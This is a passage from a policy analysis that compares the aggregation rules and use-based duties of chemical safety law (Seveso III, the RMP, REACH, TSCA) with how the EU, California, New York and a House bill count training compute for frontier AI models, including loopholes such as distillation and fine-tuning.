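The prescription rule had little effect on the overall drug market. Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi, and noted that about 80% of the US supply came from Mexico. A study by the National Alliance for Model State Drug Laws, published on the Oregon Legislature's website, suggests that cheap imports may have caused some of the decline in labs. Fewer labs still meant fewer fires, burns and contaminated houses. Recorded sales and prescriptions of the medicine in Mississippi fell from about 749,000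 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, and some of the people who went without it must have been ordinary patients.

Both states have since dropped the prescription rule. Mississippi's legislature voted first, which left Oregon as the last state with such a rule (Jefferson Public Radio, 2021). According to the Tallahatchie News, drug makers by then relied less on pseudoephedrine because alternatives had become cheaper and easier to get. Oregon went back to quantity limits, which match the federal limits of 3.6 grams per purchase and 9 grams in 30 days (Oregon Legislature, *Oregon Laws 2022*, 2022).

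### Rules for adding amounts together

Chemical regulators have a simpler task than pharmacists because tanks stay in one place and have known owners. The regulators' main defence against splitting is the aggregation rule, which determines which amounts, sites or companies they count together against a threshold.

Seveso III adds up different substances as well as different tanks. If each substance on a site is below its own threshold, the operator applies the summation rule, dividing each amount by its threshold and adding the results:

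q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the amount on site and Q the threshold. If the sum is 1 or more, the European Union's directive covers the site. Take a cold store with 6 tonnes of chlorine for treating water and 25 tonnes of ammonia for refrigeration. The lower-tier thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes, so

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

and the site is in the lower tier. The operator repeats the sum with the upper-tier thresholds of 25 and 200 tonnes. This gives 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, so the upper-tier duties don't apply.

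Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site might hold 30 tonnes of a poison that doesn't burn and 30 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas, each with a threshold of 50 tonnes. The health sum and the physical sum are then 0.6 each, and because neither reaches 1, the site stays outside the directive. Keeping the sums separate makes sense if the poison leaks on its own, but less sense if the gas explodes and breaks open the poison tank.

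The RMP doesn't add different chemicals together in this way. A process with 2,000 pounds of chlorine and 9,000 pounds of ammonia is below the separate thresholds of 2,500 and 10,000 pounds, so the RMP doesn't apply. Seveso's method would divide each quantity by its threshold and add the results, giving 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which is above the trigger of 1.

Seveso's 2% rule keeps trivial amounts of a substance from pushing a site over the threshold. The operator may ignore a substance present only in amounts of up to 2% of its threshold if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For chlorine in the lower tier, 2% is 200 kilograms. A small cylinder in a remote workshop would qualify, but the same cylinder beside a large ammonia tank might not. The rule already appeared in the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), which Seveso III replaced.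 Seveso III, like the older directive, counts the maximum amount present or likely to be present at any one time, so a plant can't stay below a threshold by averaging over the year or running down its tanks before an inspection.

To stop operators from splitting a site on paper, Seveso III requires them to count all the dangerous substances in an "establishment". The directive (LawPlayer's copy) defines this as the whole location under one operator's control, including shared infrastructure. But if two independent companies share an industrial estate, each counts only its own stock.

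Under the RMP, vessels belong to the same process if pipes connect them or if they are close enough for a single accident to involve both. Two unconnected 2,000-pound chlorine containers side by side count as 4,000 pounds, well above the threshold. If the company moves one to the far end of the site, the RMP no longer applies, but the largest likely release is also halved. The American rule therefore rewards separation that makes people safer, though it is easier to get around than the European rule.

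Under American law, adjoining properties in the same industry count as one site if the same person controls them, or if companies under common control do. A parent company therefore can't divide a process between two subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. The RMP exempts rail cars in transport but counts them if a plant connects them for unloading or uses them for storage.

None of these rules helps if the substance isn't on the list, the operator doesn't report it, or the dangerous goods belong to a neighboring business. All three gaps mattered in two well-known accidents.

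### West, Texas, 2013

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and several schools. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that the company had stored the fertiliser in wooden bins inside a wooden building.

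Neither the RMP nor OSHA's Process Safety Management rule listed ammonium nitrate. EPA's list included explosives until 1998, but this grade of ammonium nitrate counted as an oxidiser, a substance that helps other things burn, so it would not have been listed even then. The site came under the RMP because it also held up to 54,000 pounds of ammonia. Its accident plan therefore covered an ammonia leak but not the fertiliser that destroyed the site.

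CFATS did list ammonium nitrate, with a theft threshold of 2,000 pounds for this grade. The company had told the Texas health department that it held up to 270 tons, or 270 times the threshold. But it had never filed the security questionnaire with the Department of Homeland Security, which didn't know the site existed. Nobody had compared the state's records with the Department's. In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to coordinate better and share their data, and the Department began checking its records against those of EPA and the states.

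Better reporting under CFATS might not have prevented the explosion, since the programme mainly addressed theft and attack. The Safety Board instead recommended that EPA add the fertiliser to the RMP list and that OSHA extend its rules. EPA left the list unchanged when it revised the RMP in January 2017, so a site that held the fertiliser but no listed chemicals was subject only to the general duty of care.

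The site would probably have fallen outside Seveso's broader rules too. The directive's lower-tier threshold is 1,250 tonnes for ammonium nitrate fertiliser of this strength that passes a detonation test. West had 270 tons (about 245 tonnes), or 0.2 of that threshold. It also had about 24.5 tonnes of ammonia, or 0.49 of the 50-tonne threshold for ammonia. Even when these ratios are added together, as the directive requires, the total is about 0.7, below the 1 at which the directive applies.

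### Rouen, 2019

On 26 September 2019, a fire in the French city of Rouen burned on both sides of the boundary between an upper-tier Seveso plant and warehouses that were not classified as a Seveso site. Lubrizol, which makes additives for engine oil, ran the plant. Normandie Logistique ran the warehouses and stored some of Lubrizol's products in them. The fire consumed more than 9,000 tonnes of goods, over 4,000 of them in the warehouses. Nobody died, but the smoke formed a plume about 22 kilometres long, and officials restricted the sale of food from farms beneath it.

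Lubrizol was already in the upper tier, so storing goods in the warehouse next door did not help it avoid a threshold. But it still put part of the danger outside the strictest rules, because Lubrizol's safety report and emergency plan covered only its own site and the warehouse operator had no equivalent duties. Residents wanted to know what they had breathed, but officials needed several days to publish a full account of what had burned.

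The Seveso directive partly addresses this. Authorities must identify Seveso sites that are close enough together for one to make an accident at another more likely or more serious. The operators of those sites must exchange information and cooperate in informing neighbouring sites that the directive doesn't cover. But the owner of a neighbouring warehouse still doesn't have to write a safety report as a result, and the summation rule still counts only the substances within a single site.

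A French Senate inquiry concluded in 2020 that the country's policy for preventing industrial accidents had serious blind spots. That September, the government tightened its fire safety rules for warehouses and required operators of many hazardous sites to keep an up-to-date inventory that they could hand to the authorities during an accident.

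## How developers can fall below compute thresholds and what the counting rules catch

Chemical aggregation rules determine which tanks, sites and companies an operator must count together. AI laws need similar rules for computation, because developers rarely make a model in one training run. A developer may generate training text with an older model, fine-tune the new one several times, merge it with another and give part of the work to a subsidiary. Any of these steps can leave computation out of the total.

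*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four ways to improve a model without a matching rise in the compute that counts towards a threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use it to train a new one, enlarge it, or let it compute for longer when it answers questions. The paper covers President Biden's executive order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, and the EU AI Act, but it was written before the Commission explained the Act's counting rules. Later texts have closed some of the gaps.

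### Which computation counts

The European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, advising the Commission, proposed a narrower test, under which compute counts if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to that model. The American definitions are shorter. California's, in the copy on Counsel Stack, is almost identical to the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

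| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | No, if other models could use the data | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No | No | Not mentioned |
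| Training existing models that the developer then merges | Yes | Yes, but any shared base only once | Not mentioned |

The counting rules all include fine-tuning, which closes the clearest gap in the executive order. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would have counted fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15. Since loss varies by about 1% by chance, they looked for the extra compute that would lower it by 2%:

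0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up. The minimum was meant to spare regulators from tracking routine fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues suggested a similar allowance that would let developers skip tracking minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. A model that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could then be counted as below the EU threshold.

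The FRONTIER Act's compute-counting rule has a drafting problem. The count includes any "other substantial modification", but the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model. One of the bill's examples is releasing the weights, which takes no training compute.

The Commission and its advisers disagreed about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude it when the data was reusable, partly so that companies that generate their own data would be treated like those that acquire it elsewhere. They also doubted that anyone could count it reliably. One well-known dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. But the Commission followed the AI Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that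 count. As worded, the exception for public data would let a developer exclude this compute by publishing the data. Few developers are likely to do this with valuable data, because their competitors could use it too.

The choice of counting rule can make an even larger difference for merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 9 × 10^24 operations, as specialised parts of one larger model. Under the Commission's rule, the total is 9 × 10^25, nine times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component for this kind of model, which gives 9 × 10^24 and leaves it below the threshold. They accept that developers could hide compute this way, and say regulators should reconsider this approach if anyone does.

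None of these texts counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy use into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation because it happens after the developer has supplied the model. A regulator would struggle to hold a developer to a total that its customers can raise at any time.

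### Distilled models

Distillation is harder to deal with, because most of the relevant compute went into a different model. Suppose a developer has a model with 405 billion parameters that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The developer has this "teacher" write 2 trillion tokens of text, and trains a "student" with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six:

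Writing: 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24

Training: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^23

The student's total is about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, the teacher must generate 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations and puts the student above the threshold. The Commission's rule is therefore more likely to catch developers who discard most of the teacher's text than those who use most of it.

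However, the Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mention distillation as one reason the boundaries are hard to draw. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's blog post, concludes that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the larger one was. By the same logic, a student might inherit its teacher's systemic-risk status when one company makes both. But the Commission excludes the teacher's training compute even where teacher and student count as the same model, so the guidelines do not settle the question.

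Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies: covering the student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained with the help of earlier ones. They chose tenfold because they say such help can cut the compute needed by up to that much, but the savings they report vary widely. In one experiment, the best distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute (a factor of 2.5), while the developers of a small model called MiniMA distilled it from a larger one with 50 times less compute. The first remedy looks sounder because it depends on whether the teacher is above the threshold, not on an estimate of the compute saved. Officials could not adopt the second by regulation under the FRONTIER Act, which would only let them raise the Act's compute threshold.

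A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student model. California's law would still cover the developer, because it applies as soon as the developer starts training the teacher. In the EU, the Commission regards a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others. An unreleased teacher might qualify.

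The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at roughly $7 million, so $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24. The student model in the example above would have cost around $1.4 million, so the clause, which was aimed at large projects, would not have covered it.

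The amendments of March 2026 replaced this definition with California's, which removed the distillation clause before it took effect. Some earlier summaries, including one in the National Law Review, say that distilled models remain covered. The stated reasons for the change were general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the governor's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and says that the amendments addressed this by aligning the bill with California's law. Specific arguments for or against the distillation clause are hard to find. The clause was partly vague, because someone would have had to decide whether a student model's capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to its teacher's. But it also covered a hazard that cannot be detected from the student's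 own compute, and nothing in the amended definition replaces it.

### The EU's one-third rule

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission considers the modifier a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

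Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company could train the model on another 5 trillion tokens and stay below that threshold. Much smaller changes can matter, and the table scales some examples to a model of this size. The example of UL2R, a method of further training on a different mix of tasks, comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, and the others come from Erben and colleagues.

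| Change | Share of original compute | Operations at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training Tülu 405B on preferred answers, which raised an average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 | About 0.001% | 5 × 10^20 |
| UL2R, which can greatly improve performance on some tasks | 0.1% to 1% | 3.8 × 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning a small model for maths, which raised its score from 45% to 68% | About 2% | 7.6 × 10^23 |
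| Teaching DeepSeek-R1 to reason | About 25% | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| The one-third line | 33% | 1.27 × 10^25 |

Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests is ordinary fine-tuning, so it would normally fall far below the threshold too. The rule measures the size of a modification and takes little account of its purpose.

The Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this. It chose a large fraction because it thinks the original developer cannot foresee how such extensive changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee smaller changes and allow for them in its own risk assessment. That can work if customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can set limits. If the developer has published the weights, it can test how easily somebody could remove the model's refusals, but it cannot stop anyone from doing so. The Commission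 admits that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking.

A developer that crosses the threshold by modifying a model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the developer must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

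A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute must use a third of the legal threshold as its limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, roughly a quarter of the ordinary limit in the example above. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore bring customers who modify its model under the rules at a lower amount of compute.

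The one-third test also leaves a gap for models just below the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. But the first company's model was below it, and the second company added only 31% of the original compute, which is less than one-third. On the indicative test, neither has to notify the Commission, though the first company would have had to if it had done the extra training itself. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still designate such a model, or find that the change was significant despite its size.

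### Which companies count together

American AI laws add up revenue across affiliates, and the FRONTIER Act also adds up their AI spending, but the laws are less clear about whether to combine affiliates' compute. New York used to define a large developer by compute, but its amendments adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

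Suppose a parent company owns two laboratories. One trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the other fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but neither laboratory has used that many. California defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", so on a literal reading neither laboratory qualifies, though a court might well treat them as one developer. American chemical law is clearer, because the Risk Management Program (RMP) treats adjoining sites under common control as one and counts the chemicals in their tanks.

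California's wording protects small firms that fine-tune somebody else's frontier model, since they have not used 10^26 operations themselves. The FRONTIER Act defines developers more loosely. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and it includes the original run when counting a modified model's compute. A start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars could arguably count as a developer, although the sponsors can hardly have intended this.

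The bill's definition of an affiliate also mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it omits subsidiaries that the parent controls directly, which are the most common kind. This looks like a drafting error that a committee could easily correct.

The Commission treats further development done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor or instructing a subsidiary to finish the training. If the two companies act independently, the one-third rule applies instead.

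### Cutting compute and cutting chlorine

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball objects that compute is a cost developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He contrasts this with American banking law, which regulates banks partly by size. Banks generally want to grow, so they have less incentive to stay below a size threshold.

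The contrast is slightly overstated, since the American factories in the previous section did appear to shrink to avoid regulation. Developers also do not necessarily use less compute overall. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to spend its efficiency gains on larger models. But Ball is right that the market rewards developers for reaching any given level of capability with less compute, whether or not a law regulates compute.

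Chlorine also costs money, so a plant may be glad to store less of it. Cutting the stock reduces the largest possible release, whatever the manager's motive. But if a developer finds a way to train the same model with 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26, the model falls below the American threshold and can still do as much harm. The hazard may even spread further, because more companies can now afford to reproduce the model.

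The comparison is closer when a developer stops training early or uses less data, because the resulting model is weaker and probably less hazardous. Lower compute becomes a weaker safeguard as methods improve, and it is weakest where a developer can learn from a stronger existing model.

An aggregation rule cannot solve this problem, because an efficient method gives a lower total even when a developer counts every operation correctly. Pistillo and Villalobos try to correct for this by adjusting the threshold for each method, for example by halving it for enlarged models. Regulators would then need to reliably estimate how much compute each new technique saves, and published estimates for enlarged models range from 20% to 76%.

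### Gaming and checking

Neither Pistillo and Villalobos nor Erben and colleagues document a case in which a developer deliberately stayed below a compute threshold to avoid its duties. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do. Erben and colleagues say there is no evidence that combining models will become a common way around thresholds, but that statement covers only one technique. Deliberate gaming is therefore a plausible risk but not an established practice, unlike the pooled purchases of cold medicine.

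The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance. California's law took effect in January 2026 and the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August, so there has been little time for a pattern to appear. Developers also rarely publish how much compute they use. Bennear could study factories that dropped below a threshold because Massachusetts made them report how much of each chemical they used, and nobody has a similar record for AI. Motive would also be hard to prove, because a developer that used less compute can always say it wanted to save money.

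For now, regulators depend mainly on developers' own figures. A notification to the Commission must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Providers of general-purpose models must also document their computing resources, training time and energy use, and supply this information on request. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would not help find developers that wrongly claim to be below the threshold, because it would apply only to developers that already count as large and would check whether they follow their own frameworks.

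Erben and colleagues describe several further checks, most of which are proposals. The easiest is to require developers to estimate compute with both standard formulas, one based on chips and the other on parameters and data. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a gap of more than tenfold would be suspicious. The regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. These checks can expose mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that invents a consistent set of numbers would pass them all.

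Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they know how many chips a customer used and for how long. But some developers own their data centres or are closely tied to the cloud company, and others could divide a run among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's legal authority to demand customers' usage records is unclear.

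A regulator could also compare a model's test scores with its reported compute and investigate when the scores are higher than expected for that compute. But an honest developer with an unusually efficient method would look the same as one that underreported its compute.

An undeclared training run is even harder to find. At West, Texas, comparing two agencies' records would have exposed the missing report. The nearest equivalent in AI is a register of large chip clusters. Biden's executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100 chips, but that requirement ended with the order. Erben and colleagues suggest rebuilding such a list from public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, since a developer's engineers know how long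 a run lasted and how many chips it used.

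## How chemical law adds duties that depend on use and setting

Rules for adding amounts together determine only whether a law applies. After that, most chemical regulators stop relying on quantity. A site's duties may depend on who lives nearby, and a company's duties may depend on how its customers use the substance. In a few laws, duties depend on use without any threshold having to be met first.

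### The three levels of the Risk Management Program

A process that holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance comes under the US Risk Management Program (RMP), whether it is in a desert or beside a school. The setting then helps determine which of three levels applies. EPA's *Applicability of Program Levels*, a guide for plant operators, describes three tests:

1. Distance to the public. The operator works out the worst-case release, usually the loss of everything in the largest vessel, and how far away it could seriously injure people. If a home, school, office or park lies within that distance, the process cannot be in Program 1, the lightest level. Roads don't count, and farmland counts only if people are routinely there.
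2. Accident history. A process is also barred from Program 1 if, in the past five years, a release from it killed or injured somebody off the site or led to a clean-up in a protected natural area. An evacuation alone does not count.
3. Coverage by other rules. A process that fails either test goes into Program 3 if OSHA's Process Safety Management rule covers it, or if it belongs to one of ten industries with relatively many reported releases, such as oil refining. Otherwise it goes into Program 2.

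| Level | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Program 1 | Analyse the worst case, coordinate with local emergency services and certify that no further prevention is necessary |
| Program 2 | Also analyse an alternative accident scenario, set up a management system, prepare for emergencies and run a seven-part prevention programme, including training and maintenance |
| Program 3 | The same, with a twelve-part prevention programme that is almost identical to OSHA's |

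The current regulation, in eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability*, keeps these tests. (Later amendments moved the paragraph on Program 1, and two cross-references now point to a list of compliance deadlines instead.)

A plant with chlorine rarely passes the distance test, because a worst-case release of a toxic gas usually travels several miles. The test matters more for flammable substances. According to EPA, a process with 20,000 pounds of most listed flammables will probably qualify for Program 1 if no public places are within about 400 yards.

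Because of the third test, a facility's program level does not reliably rank its danger to the public. One of EPA's examples is a farm supplier with a 200-ton tank of ammonia, 40 times the threshold, close to the centre of a small town. It belongs in Program 2 because OSHA's rule does not cover it and retailing is not one of the ten industries. A publicly owned waterworks may be in Program 2 in one state and Program 3 in another, because federal OSHA cannot regulate local governments but a state that runs its own worker-safety programme can. EPA adopted the test to avoid imposing two different prevention programmes on the same equipment.

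### A plant whose neighbours change

In another EPA example, a warehouse stores 80 drums of isopropylamine, a flammable liquid. Each 55-gallon drum holds roughly 315 pounds, so the total is about 25,000 pounds, well above the 10,000-pound threshold.

The threshold counts all 80 drums, but the worst-case calculation uses only one, because the rule looks at the largest single vessel. EPA's simple formula for an exploding vapour cloud is

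D = 17 × (0.1 × W × h)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres at which the blast could still partly demolish a house. W is the weight of fuel in kilograms, and h is its energy per kilogram compared with TNT. The 0.1 assumes that a tenth of the energy goes into the blast. For one drum, W is about 143 and h about 7.8, so

D ≈ 17 × (111.5)^(1/3) ≈ 82 metres

EPA rounds this distance to 0.05 miles, or 88 yards. The warehouse stands 50 yards inside the fence, and the nearest neighbour, another factory, is 100 yards beyond the fence. The factory is therefore 150 yards from the warehouse, outside the 88-yard distance. The warehouse has also had no accident that affected people off the site, so it qualifies for Program 1.

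Now suppose a builder puts up houses whose gardens begin 25 yards from the fence. Gardens count as part of a home, so the nearest public place is now 75 yards from the drums and the process no longer qualifies. It moves to Program 3 because OSHA's list includes isopropylamine, with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. The operator must meet Program 3's requirements and send EPA an updated plan within six months, although the warehouse holds the same chemicals as before. Much of the prevention work should already exist, since OSHA's rule applied all along. The operator still has to add an alternative accident scenario and a management system, and do more to prepare for emergencies.

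The operator could return to Program 1 by moving the drums further from the fence. The operator would also formally qualify with drums half the size, because the blast distance falls with the cube root of the weight, to about 70 yards. Smaller drums would reduce the blast from one drum but do little to limit a fire that spread through the whole warehouse. EPA warns that these distances are estimates and advises operators to choose the higher program level when the margin is too small to document.

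The builder has no duties under the RMP. The EU's Seveso III Directive places duties on site operators and also requires member states to take account of safe distances when they plan new housing near hazardous sites.

### A general duty at any quantity

The general duty clause of the Clean Air Act applies even to substances that are not on the RMP list or are held in amounts below the RMP thresholds. Since November 1990 it has required anyone who produces, handles or stores an extremely hazardous substance at a fixed site to identify the hazards of an accidental release, to design and maintain a safe facility, and to limit the harm of any release. Congress did not define "extremely hazardous". EPA asks whether a short exposure could cause death or serious harm because the substance is, for example, toxic, flammable or corrosive.

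Suppose a cold store has 6,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system. The RMP threshold is 10,000 pounds, so the owner files no plan. EPA can still bring a case if inspectors find corroded pipes and no leak detectors. It would typically compare the plant with the refrigeration industry's safety standards and argue that the owner should have recognised the hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. This reasoning comes from a similar duty in worker-safety law, on which Congress modelled the clause. EPA can order repairs and seek civil penalties, and inflation adjustments have raised the maximum from $25,000 a day in 1990 to more than $120,000. Private citizens cannot sue over a breach of this clause, although they can sue over many other breaches of the Clean Air Act.

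The clause covers quantities below the threshold, but its requirements are less certain. An owner can look up whether 6,000 pounds is below the limit, but not how many leak detectors are enough. The clause requires no filings, so EPA has no register of the sites concerned, and cases often begin with an accident or an inspection for another purpose. The clause was in force before the explosion at West, Texas, and did not prevent it.

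### REACH's chain of information

An American plant operator can see its own tanks and most of its neighbours, but a company that sells a solvent to a thousand customers cannot see their workshops. REACH therefore divides the work of managing risk between suppliers and users.

The duty starts with quantity. A company that registers at least 10 tonnes a year of a substance must assess its safety, and if the substance is hazardous, the assessment must cover each use that the company supports. For human health, the central calculation is

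risk ratio = estimated exposure / safe level

Suppose animals show no effects from a solvent at 500 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The company divides this by a safety factor, say 25, to allow for differences between species and between people, which gives a safe level of 20. Exposure counts as adequately controlled if its ratio to the safe level is below 1. The company estimates that a worker who sprays the solvent in an open workshop is exposed to 60 milligrams per cubic metre, so the ratio is 3 and the use is unsafe. If an extractor fan removes 80% of the vapour, exposure falls to 12 and the ratio to 0.6, so the use is adequately controlled.

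The supplier writes the result into an exposure scenario, which describes the conditions under which a use is safe. Here the scenario would require extraction of at least that efficiency for spraying. The supplier attaches the scenario to the safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards and handling that goes to business customers.

A workshop that buys the solvent must then compare its own practice with the scenario. If it sprays without a fan, it has several options:

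- It can install the fan.
- It can tell the supplier about its use in writing and ask for a scenario that covers it. A supplier that finds the use unsafe must refuse and explain why to both the customer and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).
- It can switch to another supplier or another substance.
- It can assess the use itself and write its own chemical safety report.

In the last case it must also report the unsupported use to ECHA. After receiving the data sheet, the workshop has six months to report and twelve months to comply. A firm that uses less than a tonne a year can skip the full safety report, but it still has to notify ECHA and control the risk.

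Companies must also pass information back up the supply chain. If the workshop finds that the recommended gloves dissolve in the solvent, it must tell the supplier.

The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In its 2018 review of REACH, the European Commission judged the law effective overall but made improving the quality and workability of these extended data sheets one of its priorities. In a 2023 enforcement project, national inspectors checked more than 2,500 safety data sheets and found that 35% did not comply, because of outdated formats or faulty contents. Inspectors in an earlier project found faults in 52%, so the sheets appear to have improved, although the two projects did not apply identical rules. Neither figure shows how many workshops follow the advice or how well workers are protected, since workers may never see a correct sheet and some faults may concern only layout.

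### Permission and bans by use

REACH has stricter rules for the most worrying substances, which the EU places on an authorisation list. Once a deadline has passed, nobody may use a listed substance without permission for that particular use. This applies even below one tonne, though some uses, such as small-scale research, are exempt. An applicant must show that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each permission has a review date.

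Under a restriction, by contrast, a substance stays legal except for the uses that the EU bans or limits. Methylene chloride, for example, is a solvent whose vapour can kill a person in a closed room. The EU bans paint strippers containing it for consumers and for most tradespeople, who may be working in a customer's bathroom. Industrial sites may still use them if they have good ventilation and protective equipment, because regulators trust factories, but not householders, to control exposure to the same hazard.

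Authorisation becomes harder to manage when a supplier applies on behalf of its customers. The Commission allowed a group of companies to supply chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, for metal plating and other surface treatments at many sites. In April 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled most of that permission because it found that the application lacked required information on workers' exposure, and that the Commission had not properly established the absence of alternatives for such broadly described uses. The case suggests that a single application for many customers, though it saves a lot of paperwork, can omit facts needed to decide whether to allow a use.

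### New uses and exempt uses under TSCA

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) includes use in its basic test, which requires EPA to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use". These conditions range from manufacture to disposal. JD Supra's *EPA Amends Procedural Framework Rule* explains that they are the circumstances that are intended, known or reasonably foreseen, and that EPA has some judgement over which circumstances count.

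EPA can also designate a particular use of a chemical as a significant new use. Suppose it has approved a coating chemical that companies apply with rollers, but worries that spraying it would put droplets into workers' lungs. It can issue a rule that makes spraying a significant new use. According to an August 2026 notice reproduced in ModernAction's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (24-5.5e)* (2026), anyone who wants to make or process the listed substances for such a use must notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand, which starts a review. They cannot begin until EPA has finished the review and taken any required action. Some of these rules also treat production above a stated volume as a significant new use.

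This tool works only if EPA knows what companies already do. Inhance Technologies had treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983, a process that can create PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. EPA did not know this when it made the relevant use of certain PFAS a significant new use in 2020, and it later ordered the company to stop. In *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit threw out the orders, holding that a decades-old process could not be a new use merely because EPA had just learned of it. EPA could still regulate the process under another part of TSCA, but that route is slower and requires it to weigh costs.

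TSCA's exemptions depend on purpose too. A company may make small quantities of a new substance for research without giving EPA the usual notice. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn the people involved of any known health risks. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs rather than a fixed amount, so it might be a few grams for a laboratory analysis and many kilograms for a trial in a pilot plant.

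Before test marketing, which supplies the substance to customers, the company must apply to EPA and state how much it will distribute, to how many customers and for how long. EPA then has 45 days to decide whether the trial would present an unreasonable risk. The controls therefore increase as the substance moves from the laboratory to a few customers and then to general sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts the rules for novel chemicals among the closest precedents for governing AI systems that developers use only internally.

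### The whole substance or each use

Since Congress strengthened TSCA in 2016, EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether to judge a substance as a whole or use by use, and methylene chloride became the test case.

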